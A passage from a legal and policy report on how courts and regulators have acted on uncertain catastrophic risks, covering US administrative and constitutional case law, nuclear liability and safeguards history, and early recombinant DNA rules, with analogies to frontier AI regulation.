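Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court was stricter in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene case). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies linked benzene to leukemia at much higher exposures. For exposures of 10 parts per million or less, OSHA had only one study, by Dow Chemical, which found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers when 0.2 were expected. The researchers did not think this proved a link, because the three had probably worked with other carcinogens.

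OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe and set the limit as low as industry could manage, without trying to estimate the risk at 10 parts per million. The new limit required about $266 million in equipment and reduced exposure for about 35,000 workers. An industry witness estimated that it would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years.

The Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit "at least more likely than not" presented a significant risk. The agency did not have to show that the harm itself was more likely than not, because a risk can be significant even when the chance of harm is small. Stevens said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider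 a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing gasoline vapor significant.

The examples fit catastrophes poorly because they describe the risk to one exposed person. Suppose there were a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an AI-related event that killed a million Americans. Each American's risk would be about 1 in 330,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 7,300 over a 45-year working life. That is lower than the risk in the gasoline example, yet the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Stevens said his test was not "a mathematical straitjacket", so an agency could argue that the number of people who would die at once matters. It would be safer to write that into an AI statute.

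The plurality also said that OSHA need not wait for deaths or reach scientific certainty, and could make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. It rejected the rule because OSHA had made industry prove benzene safe. An agency that presumed every model above a computing threshold to be dangerous would risk losing for the same reason, unless Congress had put the burden of proving safety on developers. Stevens noted that Congress had put that burden on industry for some toxic substances.

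He also suggested that OSHA could gather evidence by requiring air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the legal limit. It could then use the results to check its assumptions and tighten the limit if necessary. His suggestion is a strong legal precedent for requiring evidence from AI testing and incident reports before imposing tighter controls.

### Deference and cost

Courts are more lenient with scientific predictions. The Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) concerned a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume buried nuclear waste would never leak. The Commission admitted that this was uncertain, since water might enter the salt beds where it expected to bury the waste. The appeals court had struck down the rule because it kept that uncertainty out of every licensing decision.

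The justices reversed that decision 8–0. They gave weight to the assumption's narrow purpose, the cautious figures elsewhere in the same table, and the Commission's open discussion of what could go wrong. They also said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

Advocates of precaution often cite that principle, but here the Court used it to uphold an assumption of no harm. Phillips-Robins reads the Court to have let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances. An agency that studied frontier AI and decided not to regulate it could claim the same deference if it disclosed the uncertainties and explained its choice.

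In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that EPA had to consider cost before deciding that a rule was appropriate. Congress had told EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and EPA made that finding without considering cost. EPA later estimated that the regulation would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits it could quantify were $4 million to $6 million a year from reducing the hazardous pollutants and $37 billion to $90 billion a year from reducing other pollutants.

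The Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis in dollars, and it didn't decide whether the benefits from other pollutants counted. For an AI rule under similar wording, a break-even calculation might be enough if it came with reasons to believe the rule would break even. The statute's wording matters here as well. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court addressed a question left open in the Benzene case and held that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits. The D.C. Circuit held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) that nuclear regulators may not consider cost when setting the basic level of protection.

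### When a legislature may guess

Legislatures usually face a much easier test, called rational-basis review. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), satellite television operators objected that Congress had made some of them obtain local franchises while exempting others that served buildings under common ownership. The Supreme Court upheld the distinction, holding that a legislature may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence". Challengers lose if anyone can think of a plausible reason for the law, even one the legislature never gave.

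A law requiring AI developers to test models or secure their computers would probably face this test if it regulated only conduct. A sponsor could defend it in court without showing that a catastrophe was likely or that any model had ever hurt anyone. Judges applying this test leave it to voters to decide whether the legislature should have better evidence.

### When the law compels speech

The test changes if a law burdens speech. *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) concerned a 1992 law that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. Congress feared that cable companies would otherwise drop the stations and put them out of business. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that burden speech without targeting its content. Justice Kennedy wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the law will in fact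 reduce them. The justices sent the case back because the record did not yet show this.

The government spent 18 months gathering more evidence, and in 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. It accepted that Congress need not wait for the whole harm to occur, and asked only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. *Turner* therefore allows laws against future harms if they rest on more than speculation.

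This matters for frontier AI because several laws make developers publish safety plans, test results or assessments of catastrophic risk. The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak, and courts apply different tests to different kinds of compelled statement:

- **Facts about a product or service.** Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.
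- **Other compelled statements.** Courts may apply strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to children, the Court said that "ambiguous proof" of harm would not do.

Even under the easier test, a required disclosure must address a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical", as the Supreme Court said in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required unlicensed pregnancy centers to post notices saying that they were not licensed medical facilities, and the Court found that the state's justification did not meet that standard.

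A duty to report an incident or state which tests a developer ran looks like the first kind, but a duty to publish an opinion about how dangerous a model is might not be. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a state requirement that online businesses assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful material (*NetChoice v. Bonta*), partly because, in the court's view, the state was using the reports to make companies police lawful speech. California could argue that a report on whether a model helps people make pathogens is different, but a developer would cite the case.

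A law that only requires publication, usually the mildest option in policy debates, may need more evidence in court than a costly testing rule. Its sponsors would be wise to put experiments, incidents and expert testimony into the record before the vote, and to ask developers for facts more than opinions. A ban on releasing a model's weights could also raise a speech claim, because the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

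### State laws and interstate commerce

State laws must also avoid unduly burdening interstate commerce, a limit courts infer from Congress's power to regulate that commerce. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts uphold a law that treats local and outside businesses alike unless its burden is "clearly excessive" compared with its supposed local benefits.

A frontier AI law in California or New York will shape what developers do everywhere, since few would train a separate model for one state. That effect alone doesn't make the law invalid. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices disagreed about how courts should weigh a law's burdens on other states against its benefits, and some doubted that judges could do it.

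A state still needs a believable benefit. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double-trailer trucks after a trial showed that they were about as safe as the trucks Iowa allowed. Opponents of an AI law could try the same approach, but it would be hard to prove at trial that a law does nothing against an event that has never occurred.

*Maine v. Taylor* (1986) gives more support to precaution. Maine banned imports of live baitfish because their parasites might harm its wild fish. The ban openly discriminated against other states, so Maine had to show that nothing less discriminatory would work. The Court upheld the ban 8–1, partly because there was no accepted way to test shipments for the parasites. It said Maine could guard against poorly understood risks even if they might prove negligible. Regulators of frontier models have a similar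 problem, because no test reliably shows that a model is safe.

The federal government has started to challenge state AI laws in court, though not yet on these grounds. BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that a December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force for this purpose. The attorney general announced it in the Justice Department memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force cannot cancel a state law itself. A court still has to grant an injunction, as JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains.

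The first known case concerns a law against discrimination rather than catastrophe. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to block a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". The Justice Department moved to join the suit later that month, arguing that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado's was also the only state law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

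The Justice Department's complaint didn't raise effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, so the case may offer little guidance on frontier laws. No court appears to have ruled yet on a challenge to a frontier law. A federal suit against a law on catastrophic harm would probably rely more on arguments about interstate commerce or conflict with federal law, and equal protection would help little.

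### Europe and trade law

European law has an explicit precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. The European Commission's *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000) says officials should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Measures should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures, and based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. Officials should review them as evidence improves and may make the producer responsible for supplying that evidence.

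The EU's General Court (then the Court of First Instance) tested the principle in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (T-13/99, 2002). Farmers added the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. In 1998 the Council of the EU withdrew the drug's authorization, although a scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

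Pfizer, the only producer, lost. The court held that the authorities did not have to prove that the risk was real or how large it was. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture, and the scientific data available at the time had to adequately support the existence of the risk. They could also reject their own committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality. The ruling is probably the clearest statement of a middle standard, which requires more than a theory but less than proof. Applied to AI, this standard would probably accept laboratory experiments more readily than theory, much as Farber's proposed guidance would.

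The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement) sets a similar standard for trade restrictions that protect food safety and animal and plant health. It shows how a treaty can handle missing evidence, though it doesn't cover AI models. Governments must base these restrictions on a risk assessment. If the science is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally on the information they have, but they must seek more and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

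The European Community lost a dispute over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones partly because its studies did not assess the particular risk it relied on. In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body said that theoretical uncertainty, which always remains because science can never prove complete safety, is not a risk that the SPS Agreement asks governments to assess. But it also said that an assessment need not quantify the risk, and that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists. Article 5.7 of the agreement would adapt well to AI, since it lets governments act early but requires them to seek more information.

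### Orders to stop

An order to halt one company's model, like a car recall, tends to need stronger evidence than a general rule, and judges may choose a gentler remedy where the evidence is weak. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), which *Ethyl* discusses, a company was dumping asbestos-like waste into a lake that supplied drinking water. According to an unproved medical theory, swallowing the waste caused cancer. The appeals court agreed that the waste endangered health, but gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was somewhat remote.

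Congress has also been wary of giving agencies the power to halt operations. The Benzene plurality noted that Congress refused to let OSHA shut down plants on its own authority, even when danger was imminent. Congress can write different rules for AI, including rules for how courts review emergency orders, as the FRONTIER Act would.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). They are asking the court to freeze frontier AI development (Nagle, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, 2026) and allege that the companies are violating California law.

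Plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction in federal court must show, among other things, that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales and other marine mammals. The Navy answered that 40 years of training there had produced no documented sonar injury. The Court lifted the limits, mainly because of the Navy's need to train. California's own courts similarly weigh the plaintiffs' chance of winning and the harm to each side in the meantime.

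Requiring proof that harm is likely is a poor fit for unprecedented catastrophes. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths could be a significant risk under the Benzene test and easily justify a $500 million law, but the event is still unlikely. Plaintiffs would do better to prove a present violation or a smaller harm already under way than to rely on a forecast of disaster.

### The ladder

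These tests measure different things, so their order is only approximate.

| Standard, weakest first | What the government or plaintiff must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A conceivable reason, with no evidence needed | *Beach* |
| Burden on interstate commerce | A believable local benefit that the burden does not clearly exceed | *Pike* |
| Factual disclosure | A harm that is potentially real, and a modest burden | *Zauderer*, *NIFLA* |
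| Agency prediction | A reasoned judgment that admits its uncertainties | *Baltimore Gas*, *Ethyl* |
| European precaution | A risk that available scientific data adequately support | *Pfizer* |
| Burden on speech | Real harm, and substantial evidence that the law will reduce it | *Turner* |
| Significant risk | Substantial evidence that a significant risk more likely than not exists | Benzene case |
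| Preliminary injunction | Likely irreparable harm, and a likely win in court | *Winter* |
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, unambiguous proof and a narrow law | *Brown* |

A duty to report incidents and test results would probably fall on the third rung, and existing evidence about AI might meet that rung's standard of proof. If a court saw the duty as compelled opinion, the duty could move up to the sixth rung or the top. A confidential report to a regulator may burden speech less than publication does, but the Ninth Circuit has objected to required assessments even when companies had to give them only to the state.

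An order to halt a model would usually fall near the seventh or eighth rung, depending on whether an agency or a judge issued it. A legislature could lower the agency's burden by using words like "endanger", putting the burden of proof on developers, or allowing short pauses that expire unless the agency produces more evidence. It has less control over the constitutional limits. If a developer persuaded a court that the order suppressed speech, the government would have to meet those limits even if the statute allowed the order.

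## How did nuclear law justify rules before any reactor disaster or diversion?

Congress began writing nuclear law in 1946, eleven years before the first large American nuclear power plant opened. The law guards against accidents that could spread radioactive material over a populated area and against governments turning material from civilian plants into bombs. Engineers and insurers shaped the rules on accidents, and diplomats shaped most of the rules on diversion.

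### What people had already seen

By the end of 1946, American bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and tests at Bikini atoll had shown that radioactivity could linger. But no reactor accident had harmed the public, and no government had built a bomb from material that another country had supplied for peaceful use.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made fissionable material a government monopoly. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) attributes the broad support for this strict control to the wartime bomb project and anxiety about international politics. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies run reactors under license. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was also promoting the industry, to ensure that reactors gave "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress imposed this duty three years before the first official estimate of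 the damage a severe reactor accident might do.

### Insuring against an accident with no probability

The 1954 Act left companies liable for accidents. By 1956 insurers had formed three syndicates that could offer about $60 million of coverage per plant. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million, but utilities wanted more than the syndicates offered. Consolidated Edison would build its reactor but refused to load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Philip Sporn, president of the American Gas and Electric Corporation, pointed out that companies needed experience with reactors to learn how likely a catastrophe was, but could not gain that experience without protection against one.

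Harold Price, an AEC official, told Congress that the agency did not expect a catastrophic accident but could not guarantee that none would happen or know how large the losses would be. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's reactor safety advisers, attributed the good record so far to careful design, skilled operation, maintenance and "a good deal of luck".

AEC staff wanted the government to cover unlimited losses because they thought any ceiling would be arbitrary. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, wanted a limit that budget-minded colleagues would accept. His committee's staff director, James Ramey, proposed $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Commissioner Willard Libby then testified that the worst accident at a mid-sized reactor would cause $50 million to $200 million in property damage. A month later the AEC sent higher estimates,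 up to $900 million for a plant the size of one then planned in Illinois. The committee kept the $500 million limit.

Representative Chet Holifield objected that "hardheaded insurance companies" would not write full coverage, and he took this as evidence of the danger. It was weak evidence that an accident was likely, since insurers may refuse a risk because it is too large or because they cannot price it. His better argument was that a company with capped liability might take undue risks with other people's lives.

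The bill stalled in 1956 in a party dispute over government-built reactors. While it was pending, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for a formal study of the worst case. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually called WASH-740. They assumed that a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. Such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

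The probability estimate came from a poll of experts, who put the chance of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes the AEC's admission that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. In September 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, about a twelfth of the property damage estimated in WASH-740, and promised that Congress would consider further help after a larger disaster.

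Lawmakers thus acted on a calculated severity and a probability that was little more than an opinion. The law they passed made nuclear power easier to build but did not make reactors safer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the Act as a model for encouraging AI developers to document their safety work. The Act's history gives that idea limited support, because Congress adopted the liability cap to get reactors built, not to reward careful operators.

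People living near two planned plants in North Carolina and South Carolina later challenged the cap and won in the US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977). The Supreme Court reversed in 1978. It treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which needs only a rational basis, and accepted that any ceiling based on such uncertain quantities would look arbitrary.

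### Putting a number on a meltdown

Reactor engineers in these years chose a set of accidents that every plant had to survive, made pessimistic assumptions about each and required several independent barriers. They did not rely on probabilities. In *ACRS Response to JCAE Questions* (Manly, 1965), the AEC's safety advisers told Congress that they would reject any plant where the worst conceivable accident was "credible", but they gave no number for what counted as credible.

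Attempts to quantify the risk went badly. In 1965 Brookhaven updated WASH-740 for larger reactors, and its worst case rose to 45,000 deaths. The AEC hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a major accident from the little operating data available. The contractor could show only that such an accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation, a rate that would allow two accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. A second method gave odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. The AEC published neither the update nor the probability estimates.

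The engineers' approach became harder to defend in 1966. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive atoms continue to decay. In a large reactor this heat is about 7 percent of full output, enough to melt through the steel vessel within hours if cooling stops. Experts reviewing two large plants realized that the melted fuel might also breach the containment building, which everyone had relied on to protect the public in even the worst accident. From then on, the case for safety depended on a meltdown being very unlikely.

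The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how unlikely a serious reactor accident was. About 60 people worked on the study for three years. By the time they finished, Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400, in 1975. The study said the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured", because none of the roughly 50 plants then operating had suffered an accident with a significant release of radioactivity.

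The team began with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. It used fault trees to estimate the chance that each system would fail, drawing on records of broken pumps and valves and operator mistakes. It then combined the possible releases with weather data and census figures, which produced 140,000 combinations.

| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
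|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The largest accident in the results had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year and would kill 3,300 people soon afterward, not counting later deaths from cancer. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance, the team expected 170 cancer deaths a year for a few decades, or several thousand in all.

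The operating record could confirm very little of the team's estimate of the core melt rate. Some 200 reactor-years without a melt rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a rate above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year. The team's estimate was 300 times lower, and the case for going that low rested on component data and on the assumption that the team had found the important ways a reactor could fail.

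The executive summary drew the most criticism. It estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely to cause an accident killing 1,000 people as a meteor was to kill that many in an American city. Critics objected that it compared well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with very uncertain ones. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the error bounds were "greatly understated", according to *Reports Summary Wash 1400*. The group still thought the study had made work on reactor safety more rational. The NRC partly rejected the study in 1979.

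The study was more useful for identifying weak points. AEC officials had expected it to confirm their one-in-a-million estimate for a meltdown. A 1974 draft instead put the chance at 1 in 17,000, and most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems at once. The AEC's rules had focused on large, dramatic failures.

### Three Mile Island and the safety goals

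On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped. Even if American plants had run for 500 reactor-years by then, the study's estimate implied only a 2.5 percent chance of a meltdown at any of them. One accident cannot prove the estimate wrong, but it is reason to suspect the true risk was higher. But the accident began with a small leak and human error, which Wellock counts in the study's favor.

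Three Mile Island was a precursor event, and the NRC then looked for others. According to *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum 2017), a post for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, analysts screened 19,400 incident reports that plants had filed from 1969 to 1979, identified 169 precursors and judged 52 of them significant. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which a workman had started with a candle, ranked second after Three Mile Island.

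The NRC and the industry disagreed about how dangerous the precursors were. When the industry analyzed the same events, its risk estimates for the ten most serious averaged about 12 percent of the NRC's. For ten serious violations since 2000, they averaged about 13 percent. Lochbaum concludes that the NRC should close the gap or stop using the method, and quotes a 1975 memo in which the NRC adviser Stephen Hanauer wrote, "You can make probabilistic numbers prove anything". Estimates that differ on the size of a risk can still help inspectors decide which equipment to check first, but they are much less reliable for deciding whether a plant is safe enough.

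The NRC addressed that question in its 1986 safety goals, which it had issued for trial use in 1983, before the Chernobyl disaster. The goals say that for people living near a plant:

- the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents
- the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes

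The Reactor Safety Study estimated an American's yearly chance of dying in any accident at 1 in 1,600, so the first limit, a thousandth of that, would be about 1 in 1.6 million. The limits are goals for the NRC's rules as a whole, not conditions of a license.

Like the significant-risk test in the Benzene case, the goals measure danger to one person at a time. A plant could meet both and still carry a small chance of killing thousands at once. The NRC also proposed that the chance of a large release of radioactivity should be below one in a million per reactor per year, which deals with that problem more directly.

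### Adequate protection and the cost of safety

The goals did not define "adequate protection", the legal minimum under the 1954 Act. Congress never set a number for it, and the NRC defines it through regulations and expert judgment. The main dispute over its meaning concerned backfits, which are changes the NRC orders at plants that are already licensed.

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission complained that the NRC's 1970 backfit rule had not made the agency systematically consider improvements to older plants. Other critics said backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and added little safety. The NRC responded in 1985 with a rule that required the benefits of most backfits to justify their costs. The rule exempted measures needed for adequate protection, but the NRC's accompanying explanation applied the cost test whenever the agency changed its view of what adequate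 protection required.

The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the Act never let the NRC consider cost. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit rejected that broad claim but struck down the rule. Section 182(a) requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection and doesn't mention cost, so the court held that the agency must decide what is necessary and impose it whatever the expense. It held that section 161 lets the agency reduce danger beyond that minimum, and there the agency may weigh costs, even with a strict cost-benefit analysis. The court also relied on the Act's history, an earlier Supreme Court decision about reactor licenses, and the NRC's own previous reading of the Act. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to keep cost out of any definition of adequate protection, and the court upheld it.

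The court said it was deciding a pure question of statutory interpretation and did not defer to the agency, so *Loper Bright* probably leaves the ruling intact. In practice, the NRC does not need a defensible probability of disaster to impose the minimum. But the ruling also makes it very important where the agency sets that minimum. "Adequate protection" is not absolute protection, and commissioners who worry about cost may be tempted to call less protection adequate without mentioning cost.

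### Reopening the old evidence

Recent changes to the NRC's instructions make that line harder to maintain. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and the NRC adopted a new statement in January 2025. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its regulations, generally decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order set a November 2026 deadline for the final rules.

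The order also told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe level. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the 1945 bombings, many of whom received much higher doses than a power plant's neighbors normally do. At low doses any effect is too small for studies to measure easily, so regulators extrapolate from higher doses. The NRC had denied petitions to abandon the model in 2021.

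Neither side can settle the matter by counting cancers near power plants. The executive order calls the model flawed, but it is the kind of cautious assumption that courts have let agencies make when reputable scientists support it. Changing it could alter dose limits and the number of cancers that analysts expect from an accident. The order cannot amend the 1954 Act, however. If the NRC counted economic benefits when deciding what protection is adequate, it would invite the same challenge that defeated the 1985 rule.

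### Safeguards against diversion

Diversion was a different problem, because governments already knew that each technical step worked. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State had made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, and any reactor that burns uranium fuel makes some plutonium. Governments did not know whether one of them would secretly use a civilian program to make plutonium for weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Its Statute allows it to inspect nuclear projects to check that they serve no military purpose, and requires it to report violations to the UN Security Council. At first it mostly inspected particular plants or shipments. Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Negotiators did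 not have to show that any member was likely to cheat, and the rule applied equally to countries that nobody suspected.

The IAEA's standard agreement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, adopted in the early 1970s, defines the goal of safeguards as "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. How quickly diversion must be detected depends on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts.

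| Material | Significant quantity | Approximate time to convert | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These thresholds come from physics and engineering, with no estimate of how often countries cheat, but they are still open to dispute. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued in 1995 that a skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kilogram of plutonium. The detection goal for separated plutonium is also longer than the shortest time needed to convert it into bomb parts, so a country could finish the parts before the inspectors' next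 check.

Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material rarely match exactly, because every measurement has some error. If a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore checks inventories more often at such plants and adds cameras, seals and surprise visits.

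The agreement also lets the IAEA's Board of Governors report a country to the Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board does not have to prove that any material went into a weapon. This is a low standard for intervening, but the first step is only a report, and the Security Council can decide to do nothing.

### India and Iraq

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, after India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. The test showed that a government could use civilian assistance to make a nuclear explosive, as the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had feared. It was not a failure of treaty inspections, because India had not joined the treaty and the IAEA did not inspect the reactor.

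Supplier countries tightened their rules within a few years. They formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export guidelines in 1978. That year, the US Congress made most nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons conditional on IAEA safeguards over all their peaceful nuclear activities. The Suppliers Group adopted a similar condition in 1992.

Iraq was a worse failure for the IAEA because it was a treaty member under regular inspection. Inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared and found no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give inspectors much wider access, and they found a large secret uranium enrichment program, part of it at a research center the IAEA had been visiting for years. The earlier inspections had relied on Iraq's own declarations, so even accurate checks missed the material and buildings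 Iraq left out.

In 1992 the Board affirmed that the IAEA could request special inspections at undeclared sites. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, but chemical analysis of samples that inspectors took there that year indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. In 1997 the IAEA approved a Model Additional Protocol, which requires countries to declare more and gives inspectors access to more places at short notice and the right to take environmental samples. Countries choose whether to accept it.

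### The evidence that did the work

The first rules rested mainly on physics. Engineers could calculate how much heat a reactor's fuel would produce after shutdown, and weapons scientists knew roughly how much plutonium a bomb required. WASH-740 used such knowledge to estimate deaths and dollar losses from an accident, which made it hard for Congress to treat the worst case as trivial. Nobody had a credible estimate of the probability of a disaster or diversion when Congress required adequate protection in 1954 or when governments agreed to inspections in 1968.

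Later evidence came largely from the reporting and inspections that the rules required. Plants' incident reports showed regulators which small failures came closest to disaster. Inspectors in North Korea caught a false declaration because they had the right to take samples. Iraq hid its program for years because routine inspections covered only what the government chose to declare.

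## How did biosecurity law act on accidents and attacks that had not happened?

Nuclear regulators could calculate a reactor's heat output, but nobody could calculate whether a new microbe would spread. Rules on dangerous biology have therefore rested on expert judgment, small incidents and, most recently, an argument about an organism that doesn't exist.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters to DNA that might enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or drug resistance,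 and on experiments that would give them genes from animal viruses. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They had no data for estimating the danger, so they sorted experiments by how dangerous each seemed and set precautions to match. The precautions combined laboratory barriers with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Participants thought a few experiments were too risky to do at all. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were binding for researchers with NIH grants but voluntary for companies.

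Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to regulate all recombinant DNA research. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created a national commission to do so. That June, while the bills were pending, specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that adding foreign DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into the cause of an epidemic. Scientists used this conclusion to lobby against the bills. Kennedy withdrew support for his own that autumn, and none passed.

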